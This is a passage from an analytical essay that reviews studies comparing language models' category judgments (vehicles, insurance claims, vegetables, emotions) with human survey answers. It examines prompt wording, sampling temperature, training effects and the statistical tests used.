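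Trucks counted as vehicles for 97% of these people, golf carts for 88%, bicycles for 67%, wheelchairs for 51%, canoes for 45%, skateboards for 32% and crutches for 5%. One of the 25 "objects" was the word *vehicle* itself, and 5 of the 73 people said it was not a vehicle, so a rate of 93% may mean that everyone who was paying attention said yes. With only 73 people, chance also matters. If half of all Americans think a wheelchair is a vehicle, the figure from this sample could easily be 11 percentage points too high or too low.

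Judges and law students disagreed among themselves about whether canoes and skateboards are vehicles, much as other people did, so legal training does not remove the uncertainty. In a smaller experiment, Tobia asked people how far they agreed that each of ten objects is "technically" a vehicle and that it is a "prototypical" vehicle. The share of people who had said an object was a vehicle correlated at .99 with the "technically" ratings and .72 with the "prototypical" ratings. For example, most people accept an airplane as a vehicle, though not a typical one.

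Tobia also tested what people can learn about a word from text alone. Some participants saw only the words that most often occur near *vehicle* in news reports, such as *electric* and *motor*, and example sentences in which a nonsense word replaced *vehicle*. They accepted typical vehicles but rejected many others. About 81% of the judges given this evidence decided that an airplane did not belong in the category. A language model that had learned only which words occur near *vehicle* might make the same mistake.

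Lee and Mouritsen, who favor using text collections in legal interpretation, object that the survey ignores the sentence in which a legal word appears. They also doubt that surveys give special access to what people know about their language. The first objection is serious for a judge applying a particular rule, but it matters less when comparing a model with people who answered the same question about the same word out of context.

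### Four ways of asking GPT-3.5

Engel and McAdams first asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo whether each of the 25 objects is a vehicle, and told it to reply only yes or no. They asked about each object 100 times, with the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, set to 1. At this setting, the share of yes answers should roughly match the probability the model assigns to "yes", so a probability of 0.7 should produce about 70 yes answers out of 100. Engel and McAdams chose GPT-3.5 over the newer GPT-4 because they worried that GPT-4's answers would vary too little.

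GPT-3.5's answer was always yes for eleven objects and always no for three. The table leaves out four of the eleven (the car, bus, automobile and ambulance), which nearly everyone accepts as vehicles.

| Object | People who said yes | GPT-3.5 answers that were yes |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 97% | 100% |
| Golf cart | 88% | 100% |
| Moped | 82% | 100% |
| Helicopter | 78% | 100% |
| Airplane | 74% | 100% |
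| Bicycle | 67% | 100% |
| World War II truck | 66% | 100% |
| Wheelchair | 51% | over 85% |
| Toy car | 30% | over 85% |
| Drone | 19% | over 85% |
| Zip line | 10% | 0% |
| Baby carrier | 8% | 0% |
| Crutches | 5% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 matched the human majority on 15 of 17 objects (these 13 and the four left out), all but the toy car and the drone, but it did not match how divided people were. A third of people deny that a bicycle is a vehicle, and GPT-3.5 never did. Its rate for the drone was at least 66 points too high, far more than chance in a sample of 73 could explain.

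GPT-3.5 accepted airplanes every time, so it did not define vehicles as narrowly as the people who saw only word-usage data. Instead, it accepted some objects too often, perhaps because its threshold was lower than people's. But a lower threshold cannot easily explain how often it accepted drones. People accept canoes, skateboards, life rafts and strollers more often than drones, so a model with human criteria and a low threshold would have accepted all of these at least as often as drones. Its rate for the canoe would then have been at least 40 points too high, a larger error than the minimum for the wheelchair. Yet Engel and McAdams single out only the wheelchair, toy car and drone as objects on which GPT-3.5 differed markedly from people. It therefore probably used somewhat different criteria as well.

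The second prompt asked GPT-3.5 to define a vehicle before classifying the object. GPT-3.5 became more categorical and accepted twelve objects every time, although models often become more accurate when they work through intermediate steps. Its definitions varied more than its classifications. One definition included any movable object designed to transport people or goods, which would cover a canoe. Another would exclude canoes because it required a mechanical device, typically used on roads.

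In their third attempt, Engel and McAdams used a belief prompt, which asks the model to estimate other people's answers instead of giving its own. They told GPT-3.5 that 2,835 people had answered the question and asked what percentage had said yes. Individual replies ranged from 0 to 100, but the average for almost every object was close to the middle of the scale, so GPT-3.5 made little distinction on average between objects that nearly everyone accepts and those that nearly everyone rejects.

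The fourth prompt asked for the same estimate in words. GPT-3.5 had to choose from "(almost) none", "very few", "few", "about half of them", "many", "very many" and "(almost) all". Engel and McAdams reasoned that language models handle such phrases better than numbers, and the results were much closer to the survey. The match was good for objects that most people accept as vehicles and worse for the rest. GPT-3.5 still overestimated how many people would accept toy cars, drones and roller skates.

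The evidence for the fourth prompt's success is weaker than it looks. To compare its answers with percentages, the researchers had to assign a number to "few", and a different number would have changed the fit. They also tested all four prompts on the same 25 objects, so the best one may have done better partly by luck. When they then told GPT-3.5 that the question concerned a ban on vehicles in a park, its answers became more cautious. By contrast, people in Hampton, Dubois and Yeh's experiment hardly changed their answers when they learned the purpose of a classification, but that experiment used different categories and purposes.

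### Simulated respondents

In *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, Kruse (2026) had a newer model, GPT-4o, imitate the survey's participants instead of estimating their combined answer. Kruse chose ten characteristics that might affect how people use the word *vehicle*, such as age, education and whether they own one, and estimated how common each was among workers on the website where Tobia had recruited participants. Kruse then used these estimates to generate 2,835 artificial people and sorted them into groups of 25 similar people.

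GPT-4o then received a description of each group's most common traits and predicted how many of its members would call each object a vehicle, again choosing from seven verbal ranges. It made each prediction 50 times. This is still a belief prompt, but about many small groups instead of one large one. Kruse reports that the predictions and the survey results did not differ significantly (p = 0.915), and that a chart of the two rates for each object shows close agreement on nearly all of them.

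The prompt also included a hint that people who take online surveys vary in how much attention they pay. Some of Tobia's participants denied that cars and buses are vehicles, and the hint gave GPT-4o a reason to expect such answers. The hint could therefore improve the match without improving GPT-4o's grasp of what a vehicle is.

### What the statistical test compared

Engel and McAdams and Kruse all relied on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures whether two sets of numbers have the same distribution. For any rate t, let F(t) be the share of the 25 objects with a yes-rate of t or less. The test finds the value of t at which the people's rates and the model's rates differ most:

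D = max |F_people(t) − F_model(t)|.

If each list contains n different numbers and D = k/n, then the probability of a gap at least this large between two random samples from the same distribution is

p = 2 Σ (−1)^(j−1) · C(2n, n − jk) / C(2n, n), for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on while jk ≤ n.

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With n = 25 and k = 4, the formula gives 2 × (0.5326 − 0.0779 + 0.0028), or 0.915. This is exactly Kruse's result, so Kruse must have compared two lists of 25 yes-rates rather than the answers of thousands of respondents. Engel and McAdams evidently did the same, because their p-values for their four prompts (.0054, .0018, .0019 and .2798) are close to those for gaps of 12, 13, 13 and 7 out of 25.

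The result of this kind of comparison does not depend on which rate belongs to which object. If GPT-4o's rates for the car and the crutches were swapped, the list would contain the same 25 numbers, so D and p would stay the same. A model could even assign the human rates in reverse order, with 97% for crutches and 5% for trucks, and still get the best possible result, a D of 0 and a p of 1.

The test can also reject a model that ranks every object correctly. Suppose a model's rates were the human rates moved nine-tenths of the way towards 50%, so that the truck scored 54.7% and the crutches 45.5%. Its rates would correlate perfectly with people's, but D would be 13/25 and p would be .0019. Engel and McAdams got the same p-value when they asked GPT-3.5 for percentages, and the average estimate was near the middle for almost every object. Their test shows that GPT-3.5's estimates were bunched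 together, but not whether they were in the right order.

A high p-value also does not show that two lists agree. With 25 objects, the gap has to reach 10/25 before p falls below .05. A model that overestimated every human rate by 20 percentage points (stopping at 100%) would have a gap of only 9/25 and a p-value of about .08. It would estimate that 65% of people accept canoes, when only 45% do, and still pass the test. Engel and McAdams acknowledge that their result does not prove the two distributions are the same.

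A better measure is the average difference between the two rates for each object:

average difference = (1/n) Σ |people's rateᵢ − model's rateᵢ|.

This is at least 20 points for GPT-3.5's direct answers on the 17 objects discussed above. Kruse gives the rates for GPT-4o only in a chart, so the chart is the best evidence that GPT-4o's predictions were close to people's, and the p-value adds very little.

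GPT-4o's training data might also have included Tobia's results. Kruse replies that memorization should have helped Engel and McAdams more, because they asked for the overall figures, which were published, while the individual answers were not. But Engel and McAdams used an older model, and GPT-4o may have memorized more. A model that had memorized the published rates could also use them to adjust its predictions for each group.

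Tobia's survey would allow a stronger test. It covered 25 items for each of the nine other words, so a prompt that worked for *vehicle* could be tried on 225 more items. Rosch collected typicality ratings for furniture, clothing and weapons, among other categories. If the same prompt predicted the answers for all nine words without further adjustment, it would be much less plausible that it had worked for *vehicle* by luck.

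### Nine versions of the same insurance question

Purushothama and colleagues tested far more items and models, and their results were much less encouraging. They used 138 short stories about insurance claims from an earlier study, in which about 30 people had judged each claim. In one story, a policy covers damage to a car and its accessories, and an accident damages a navigation system in the car. The claim depends on whether the navigation system is an accessory. Some other stories depend on what caused a loss or whether an expense was reasonable, rather than on category membership.

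The researchers presented each story to 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and versions of Llama 3 with up to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model, in nine different wordings, whether an ordinary speaker would consider the claim covered. For each model and story, they identified the verdict the model gave for most of the wordings. The last column of the table shows how the other verdicts were distributed across the wordings.

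| Question | Reply that means "covered" | Share of minority verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Is he covered, yes or no? | Yes | 3% |
| Is he covered, no or yes? | Yes | 5% |
| Is he not covered? | No | 8% |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | Yes | 8% |
| A. Not covered, or B. Covered? | B | 8% |
| A. Covered, or B. Not covered? | A | 14% |
| Do you disagree that he is not covered? | Yes | 15% |
| Do you agree that he is not covered? | No | 17% |
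| Do you disagree that he is covered? | No | 21% |

In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of story and model, the model gave both verdicts at least once. This doesn't show that the models were undecided about words like *accessory*. A model that always answered "yes", or always chose option A, would also appear to reach both verdicts on every story, because "yes" sometimes means that the claim is covered and sometimes that it is not. Six of the 15 models did give the same verdict on at least 127 of the 138 stories when the researchers asked the plainest question.

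GPT-4 usually gave the same verdict however a story was worded. It gave the same verdict to at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 stories (91%), though to all nine for only five stories. When the researchers left out the four wordings that caused the most minority verdicts, GPT-4 gave the same verdict to all five remaining wordings for 92 stories, or two-thirds. For all models together, the share was about one-third.

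Even so, GPT-4 reversed its verdict on a third of the stories when given only the five easier wordings. People are inconsistent too, as the month-long retests showed, but nobody tested the nine wordings on people in this study. Some people would surely be confused by "Do you disagree that he is not covered?" Without a human comparison, we cannot tell how much of the models' sensitivity to wording is unusual.

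Purushothama and colleagues next compared the models' verdicts with people's. They took the probability that a model gave to "covered" as its first word and subtracted the probability it gave to "not covered":

Δ = P(covered) − P(not covered).

They then measured how well a straight line through Δ predicted the share of people who considered each claim covered. GPT-4 with the plainest question gave the best result, an R² of 0.60, which means the line accounted for 60% of the variation in people's answers. The largest chat-trained Llama reached 0.52 with the same question, and no other model exceeded 0.27 with any wording. With some wordings containing a negation, the relationship reversed, and models were more likely to reject the claims that more people accepted.

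An R² of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of about .77. The highest possible correlation is below 1 because a rate based on 30 people is imprecise. If half of the population would accept a claim, the share who accept it in a sample of 30 could easily be 18 percentage points too high or too low.

With a cut-off at a Δ of −0.25, GPT-4's probabilities predicted the human majority on 83% of the stories. Always guessing "covered" would have been right on 61%, so GPT-4 made fewer than half as many errors. But the researchers fitted the cut-off to the same stories on which they tested it, so the 83% somewhat overstates its accuracy. If the two probabilities add up to 1, this cut-off counted a claim as covered even when GPT-4 gave "covered" a probability of only 38%. GPT-4 therefore seems to have been stricter than people about insurance claims, whereas GPT-3.5 had been more lenient than people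 about wheelchairs and drones.

### How good is good enough?

Purushothama and colleagues argue that a tool that gets the majority's view wrong in one case out of six is unfit for legal interpretation. People are not obviously better at predicting the majority's view. In Martinez's study, lawyers with a financial incentive to be accurate predicted it in about four disputes out of five. Those disputes came from real cases and may have been harder, so the figures don't show whether people or models are better, but they make 83% accuracy look less disappointing.

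The legal scholars David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel argue that a model need not be perfect if it is cheaper and more consistent than the present system. Kruse likewise thinks models should be compared with a judge's intuition, dictionaries and searches of text collections. These alternatives set a fairly low standard. In Tobia's data on vehicles, an individual's answer differs from the majority's about 20% of the time. When judges applied a dictionary definition without knowing which word it defined, about 30% of their verdicts contradicted the majority of judges who answered the plain question.

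Consistency is the weaker part of the optimists' case. Hoffman and Arbel tested it with only five contract disputes and 20 rewordings of each. Purushothama and colleagues report that the legal scholar Jonathan Choi later tried 2,000 rewordings of each dispute and found the models unreliable. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) showed that very subtle changes to a question could reverse a chatbot's verdict. They warn that a judge could make such a change without noticing. They suggest using chatbots to find arguments a judge may have overlooked, not to decide what a word means.

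Kruse's response to this problem is a public tool whose prompt and settings users cannot change. This would stop the two sides in a lawsuit from trying different wordings until they got the answer they wanted. A fixed prompt can still produce consistently wrong answers, though, and Kruse has compared this one's results with human answers only for the word *vehicle*. Gries, in *Ordinary Meaning in Legal Interpretation*, proposes using word embeddings instead of chatbots, partly because the results are easier to reproduce. But embeddings have so far predicted even typicality poorly, and turning a similarity score into a yes-or-no answer still requires a threshold.

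Purushothama and colleagues may have underestimated what models can do. They recorded only the first word of each answer, did not let the models work through the problem before answering, and included no reasoning models, which are trained to do so. They acknowledge that newer models might be more stable. However, the 138 stories were published in 2023, so GPT-4 and most of the other models may have seen them in training, which could have raised their scores.

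Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme tested commercial models that reason before answering and still found their answers unstable. But they asked the models which side should win a whole case, which involves much more than the meaning of a word. None of the models tested on the vehicles or the insurance claims seems to be newer than 2024. Nobody appears to have reported whether 2026 reasoning models still change their judgment about a car accessory when the question contains the word *not*.

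## Whether models reproduce the spread of human answers

About a third of people deny that a bicycle is a vehicle, but GPT-3.5 said that it was one every time, so its answers showed none of the spread found in people's. A model's answers can also vary a lot but on the wrong items, for instance on carrots but never on tomatoes. To test for either failure, researchers have to choose which of several numbers from the model to compare with human answers.

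### Four things that can be 50%

Suppose half of a sample of people say a tomato is a vegetable. The table lists four quantities that could all be 50% for the tomato.

| Quantity | How researchers obtain it | What it doesn't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who say yes | Ask many people once | Whether each person is sure |
| One person's chance of saying yes | Ask the same person again, usually weeks later | Whether other people agree |
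| The model's probability of "yes" | Read it from the model, or ask many times and count | What the model would estimate about people |
| The model's estimate of how many people say yes | Use a belief prompt | What the model itself would answer |

As in Hampton's chess example, a share of 50% could mean that people are firmly divided or that each of them is undecided. Researchers have to ask the same people again to find out which.

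Researchers can find a model's probability of answering "yes" by reading the probabilities of the possible answers from a single run or by sampling many answers and counting them. Lee, An and Thorne (2023) compared the two methods in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*. The methods should give similar results, and they did for most of the models tested. But for Stable Vicuna, a chatbot from 2023, the distance from the human answers was 0.33 with the first method and 0.50 with the second, where 0 is a perfect match. The first method used only the five most likely continuations, which may have contributed to the difference.

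A model that says yes half the time when asked whether a tomato is a vegetable could resemble one undecided person. It could also reflect a divided population, if half of the writers in its training text treat tomatoes as vegetables. The proportion of yes answers isn't enough to tell which is the case.

A model's estimate of other people's answers can differ from its own answer. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found that the distribution a model states for a survey question resembles the spread of human opinion, while its probabilities show what it would answer itself. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) calls this difference the knowledge-to-simulation gap. People can show the same gap, as when a botanist always calls the tomato a fruit but knows that half the public disagrees.

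### What sampling temperature can and cannot do

Raising a model's temperature is the obvious way to make its answers more varied. The model gives each possible next word a score z, and the temperature T determines how those scores become probabilities:

P(word i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zₖ/T).

If "yes" and "no" are the only options and the score for "yes" is higher by d, this becomes

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)).

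A model that answers yes for the tomato 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 has a d of about 0.85. It would answer yes 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 60% at a temperature of 2, and almost always at a temperature near 0. No temperature would bring the figure below 50%, so changing the temperature cannot correct a model that usually answers yes for an item most people reject.

A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, but it also makes the model reject clear members more often. If the same model accepted the carrot 99% of the time at a temperature of 1, it would accept it only 91% of the time at 2.

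*Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found a similar drawback in word associations, where higher temperatures generally made the models' answers less typical of people's. At every temperature tested, the models' answers were still less varied than those of 100 people.

Researchers can't control the temperature of many current models. When *The One-Word Census* requested a temperature of 0, which should remove nearly all variation, 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards.

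### How training narrows the answers

A model first learns to predict text written by many people, and developers then train it to be a useful assistant. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example answers. Many then add preference training, which makes the model more likely to give answers that human raters, or a system trained on their choices, prefer.

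Preference training can turn a slight preference into near certainty. A common version aims for the probabilities

P_new(answer) ∝ P_old(answer) × exp(r(answer)/β),

where r is the reward for an answer and β determines how strongly the training holds the model to its old probabilities. Suppose the old probability of "yes" is 60%, the reward for "yes" is higher by 0.5, and β is 0.1. The odds of "yes" rise from 1.5 to about 223, which makes its probability 99.6%. Nothing in this calculation requires the raters to be nearly unanimous.

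Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured how narrow the answers become. They told GPT-4o to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, and it chose A in all 200 runs. On some similar tasks, its score for the top answer was more than 14 above its score for the next, which corresponds to odds of over a million to one. Recovering a 70/30 split from such scores would require a temperature of about 17, but the service allowed at most 2.

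Jang and colleagues looked for where the narrowing begins by testing OLMo 2, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They measured the share of answers that would have to change for the model to match the requested probabilities. On average, the share was 24% before assistant training, 32% after supervised fine-tuning, 41% after preference training and 44% after a final stage that rewarded correct answers. Additional training on ordinary text and code did not cause the same problem in another model, Qwen 2.5.

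But preference training cannot be the only cause, because the share also rose from 20% to 45% in a version of Mistral whose published training included supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. *The One-Word Census* likewise found that fine-tuning made the largest difference when models had to name a member of a category. The answers of a later OLMo model matched the most common answer in the census 23% of the time before fine-tuning, 54% after it, and 58% after preference training. Part of the increase after fine-tuning may be due to the model learning to answer questions.

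Some of the preference existed before fine-tuning. Among the census's most popular answers in each category, models trained only to predict text ranked the overall favourite first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning seems to have made models give that answer more consistently. Reasoning before answering may narrow the range of answers further. Of 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

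### One answer to a survey question

In an early study, GPT-3.5's answers to some questions barely varied across repeated runs. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, gave it the questions from 14 psychology studies, about 1,000 times each, at a temperature of 1. In six studies, the answers to at least one essential question varied so little that they could not carry out the planned analysis. For example, GPT-3.5 chose a kiss from a movie star over $50 in every run.

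The model described itself as politically conservative in 99.6% of runs. When the researchers reversed the order of the answers, it described itself as liberal in 99.3%. The order of the options almost completely determined its answer. Averaging the two orders would give almost exactly 50% conservatives, which could be mistaken for a divided population.

People's answers to different questions also tend to be correlated, and the mixture model of human disagreement uses these correlations to find groups with different criteria. GPT-3.5's "liberals" and "conservatives" both gave right-leaning answers to questions about morality. A language model can therefore match the share of people who choose each answer perfectly and still fail to reproduce the groups behind those answers.

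### A distance between two sets of answers

Researchers often compare human and model answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the two distributions and m is their average, it is

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ).

Any term in which pᵢ or qᵢ is 0 counts as 0. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common.

If 50% of people accept the tomato and a model always does, then p is (0.5, 0.5), q is (1, 0) and m is (0.75, 0.25). The first sum is 0.208 and the second is 0.415, so the divergence is half their total, or 0.311. If the model accepted the tomato 80% of the time, the divergence would be only 0.073. Some researchers, including Lee and colleagues, report the square root instead, which would turn 0.311 into 0.558, so figures from different papers aren't always comparable.

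### Emotion labels

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* to study whether models are uncertain about the same texts as people. They took 2,000 Reddit comments, each of which three to five people had labelled with emotions such as joy, annoyance and approval. They deliberately included many comments on which the labels differed. Four models then labelled each comment 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures.

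| Model | Divergence from people's labels | Correlation between human and model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | .228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | .204 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.584 | .219 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.453 | .235 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the same kind of labels | 0.299 | .471 |

The last column is based on entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when answers split evenly between two options. The four general models were only slightly more uncertain about comments that people disagreed about. RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019, did considerably better after training on people's labels for other comments.

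Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced GPT-5.4-mini's divergence slightly, from 0.575 to 0.554, but its correlation with human uncertainty stayed about the same (0.216 at temperature 0 and 0.209 at temperature 1). The extra variation was therefore not concentrated mainly in the comments that people disagreed about. The higher temperature helped the two open models more, especially Qwen, whose correlation rose from 0.114 to 0.210.

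These divergences overstate the models' failure to capture disagreement, partly because three to five people give only a rough idea of how a larger group would divide. If opinion were evenly split between two emotions and three people each gave one label, a model with exactly the right probabilities would still have an average divergence of about 0.09. The models also did badly on comments whose labels all agreed, with divergences of 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Much of their divergence therefore came from choosing different emotions than people did, even in clear cases. Three of the four models used "disapproval" too often and "neutral" too rarely.

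Agreement was highest for emotions that people tend to name or signal directly, such as gratitude and love, and lowest for approval and realization. Statistical corrections based on human labels reduced the divergence by 12–14% for three of the models, but their divergence was still much higher than RoBERTa's.

### Certainty about typical and atypical birds

The items with the most spread can also differ between kinds of model. Roberts and colleagues used their sets of 50 model variants to measure how much the probability of *bird* varied after an opening such as "A robin is a". They divided the standard deviation of the 50 probabilities by their average, since larger probabilities tend to vary more. For example, an average of 0.40 for a robin with a standard deviation of 0.04 would give 10%, while an average of 0.02 for a penguin with a standard deviation of 0.004 would give 20%.

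In masked models such as BERT, which predict a missing word from the words on both sides, the variants' answers generally agreed more for typical items, much as people's do. In left-to-right models such as GPT-2, they agreed more for atypical ones. Roberts and colleagues suggest that this is because people seldom write anything as obvious as "A sparrow is a bird", so a left-to-right model's predictions for how such a sentence continues could be uncertain. They could not test this because GPT-2's training text was not available.

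Neither pattern says much about borderline members, because a model that was less certain about penguins would be following typicality, not disagreement about membership.

### Sunny skies and young faces

Adjectives such as *sunny* and *young* are a simpler test because almost any photograph can fall near their borders. In *Human-Model Divergence in the Handling of Vagueness*, Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and Van Durme (2021) examined LXMERT, a 2019 model that answers questions about images. They counted an image as borderline if even one of ten people disagreed with the others. For *sunny*, the model matched the majority's answer on 99.67% of clear images but only 69.78% of borderline ones.

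People also rated images on a slider from "no" to "yes". Their average ratings moved smoothly from one end to the other, while the model's probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that an S-shaped curve fitted people's ratings far better than the model's probabilities, which it fitted about as poorly as random numbers. But that comparison favours people, because the researchers had sorted the images by average human rating, which guarantees that the human curve rises steadily. The fact that the model's probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1 is better evidence that it differs from people, because it doesn't depend on the order of the images.

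A slider setting of 50 differs from all four quantities in the table. The raters agreed fairly well even on images in the middle of the scale, so they seem to have shared the view that the sky was somewhat cloudy. The same people might have split evenly if they could only have answered yes or no. LXMERT was trained on questions with labels that marked *cloudy* as either true or false, which did little to make it represent anything in between.

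### Temperature words

Other models do produce intermediate values. Misra and Rayz (2021), in *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing*, gave RoBERTa sentences such as "It is 70 degrees in the living room" and recorded its scores for whether various descriptions followed. *Cool* scored 0.93, *warm* 0.90, *hot* 0.71 and *cold* 0.002. The scores for *warm* and *hot* generally rose with the temperature, but with a lot of noise.

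The scores for *hot* were close to the square of those for *warm*. Zadeh's fuzzy logic represents *very* by squaring a degree of membership, so the model was treating *hot* roughly as "very warm". That relationship is sensible, but the borders of the two words were still in the wrong places. Few people would call a living room hot at 70 degrees Fahrenheit, and at 50 degrees Celsius the model favoured *cold* over *hot*. Misra and Rayz did not collect human ratings, so their results cannot show whether the gradual change in the model's scores matched people's judgements.

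Newer models can also lose distinctions between graded words when they have to act on them. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to increase the time that architects spent on innovation by varying amounts. For *slightly*, *marginally*, *somewhat* and *mildly*, the model typically set the share of time at 50%, and ten words produced only five different typical settings. A higher sampling temperature varied the settings more but did not restore the differences between words. This study also lacked human answers, so people might treat some of those words alike too. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with people on images and found that models used phrases such as *a few* and *most* for different proportions than people did.

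### Disagreement that can be read from inside a model

The best evidence that models contain information about human disagreement comes from a study of events rather than categories of things. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how events are classified as probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable. For example, baking a cake inside a freezer is impossible, while baking one inside a sigh is inconceivable.

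They began with pairs of sentences that differed in one of these ways and recorded a model's internal state at the end of each sentence. Subtracting one state from the other gave a list of numbers, and averaging these lists over many pairs gave a direction, v, that separated, say, improbable events from impossible ones. The position of a new sentence with internal state h along that direction is

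score = Σ hᵢvᵢ.

Lepori and colleagues calculated three such scores for each event and trained a simple statistical model to predict how people's answers would divide. They tested it on each event in turn after training it on the others. Its predictions matched people's answers better than predictions based on the sentence's probability, and they better identified the events on which people disagreed. The table gives some results for Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters.

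| Event | People who said it was possible | Prediction from internal states | Prediction from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |

Sentence probability barely distinguished these events. The internal states ordered them correctly, with the contested one in the middle, but implied more disagreement about staying awake for five years than people showed.

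Lepori and colleagues used human answers to work out how the three scores translate into percentages, so their method supplied the thresholds and these predictions are not the model's own answers. RoBERTa similarly needed people's labels to do well on emotions. Both results suggest that models can represent what makes a case contested, but may need human data to turn this into the right proportions. It is also unclear how far the result extends to questions like whether a tomato is a vegetable. Some people may doubt that anyone can stay awake for five days because they don't know the facts, not because *possible* has a vague border.

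### Asking for the distribution

A belief prompt, which asks a model how people's answers are distributed, avoids the narrow spread of the model's own answers. Jang and colleagues tested this on 100 questions from American opinion surveys, each with a five-point scale. When they had GPT-4o answer as 100 imaginary people with different ages, incomes and political views, on average 46% of its answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. When they asked it for the distribution instead, the figure fell to 22%. In a separate check, more than half of the imaginary people gave the same answer to a question all 50 times.

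Varying the wording and the order of the options for each imaginary person reduced the mismatch from 46% to 36%. It also brought the differences between Democrats and Republicans closer to the real ones, so the added variation was not just noise. But this doesn't show that the model's answers varied for the same reasons as people's, since people don't disagree because they saw the options in different orders.

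Estimates from belief prompts are still far from accurate. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 collections of survey questions, moral dilemmas and other tasks. A score of 100 meant a perfect match to people's answers, and 0 meant no better than assuming that people choose every option equally often. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Assistant training improved predictions for questions on which people mostly agreed but worsened them for questions that divided people. According to Hu and colleagues, this is because the training makes models better at following the instructions but also concentrates their predictions on fewer answers.

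For noun categories, the closest large test in 2026 is *The One-Word Census*, which measures what models name rather than what they accept as category members. Across 20 categories, the most popular answer made up 69% of the models' answers, compared with 36% of people's first answers. Carrots made up 92% of the models' answers for vegetables. 11% of people named the tomato first, but it made up only 0.2% of the models' answers.

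Asking for variety did not help much. When prompted for an unusual fruit, 44 models in the census answered "durian" 44% of the time and "rambutan" 34% of the time, so they had mostly replaced one set of common answers with another. A model that never names the tomato might still accept it as a vegetable when asked, or correctly estimate how many people would. Apart from Kruse's prompt for vehicles, nobody seems to have published an attempt to train or prompt a model to match the proportion of people who accept each item as a member of an ordinary noun category.

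## Whether agreement on clear members predicts agreement on contested ones

Language models usually agree with people that a carrot is a vegetable and a truck is a vehicle. They may still disagree about tomatoes and canoes, since different criteria and thresholds can give the same answers about clear cases. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether agreement on clear cases predicts agreement on contested ones for language models and ordinary noun categories. The nearest evidence, from moral judgments, word senses, images and colours, is mixed.

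### How a good overall score can hide the border

Suppose that people and a model accept eleven items as members of a category at these rates:

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 98% | 97% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Model | 100% | 98% | 97% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

The model matches people exactly on the six clear items but puts the five contested ones, D to H, in reverse order. The Pearson correlation is still 0.87 across all eleven items, though it is −1 among the contested five.

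The correlation stays high because it depends on squared distances from the average, which is 50% here. The six clear items contribute 1.40 of the 1.50 total, and the five contested items contribute only 0.10. Reversing those five lowers the numerator from 1.50 to 1.30, which gives a correlation of 1.30/1.50, or 0.87. If the researcher added ten items that everyone accepts and ten that everyone rejects, and the model got all of them right, the correlation would rise to 0.97 even though the model did no better on the contested items.

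A wrong threshold can be just as hard to notice. In the earlier vegetable example, lettuce had a fit of 9, the tomato 5.2 and the apple 2, and people's thresholds averaged 5 with a spread of 1. If a model had the same fits but an average threshold of 5.5, its rate for the tomato would be 38% instead of 58%, so the majority verdict would change. Its rates for lettuce and the apple would move by about a tenth of a percentage point at most. The items would stay in the same order, so the Spearman correlation between the model's rates and people's would be 1.

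Clear cases therefore put only loose limits on the threshold, so close agreement about lettuce and apples is compatible with very different answers about tomatoes. With any average threshold from 4.3 to 6.7, the model would accept lettuce at least 98.9% of the time and the apple at most 1.1% of the time, but its rate for the tomato would fall from 82% to 7% as the threshold rises.

### When the border follows from the centre

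If a model has learned how well each item fits a category and how people's thresholds are distributed, it needs no separate information about borderline items, because the threshold formula gives the proportion of people who would count each item as a member. Something similar may be true of people, since Hampton traces both typicality and vague membership to the way people represent concepts. If a model's representations worked the same way, good agreement on typicality would be a reason to expect good agreement on contested cases.

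Typicality ratings that are accurate enough for clear members can be too rough for contested ones, because small differences in fit to the category matter most near the threshold. On the line that Hampton fitted to McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, overrating an item's typicality by one point raises the predicted rate at which people judge it a member from 59% to 79% if the true value is 5.5, but only from 97% to 99% if it is 8.5.

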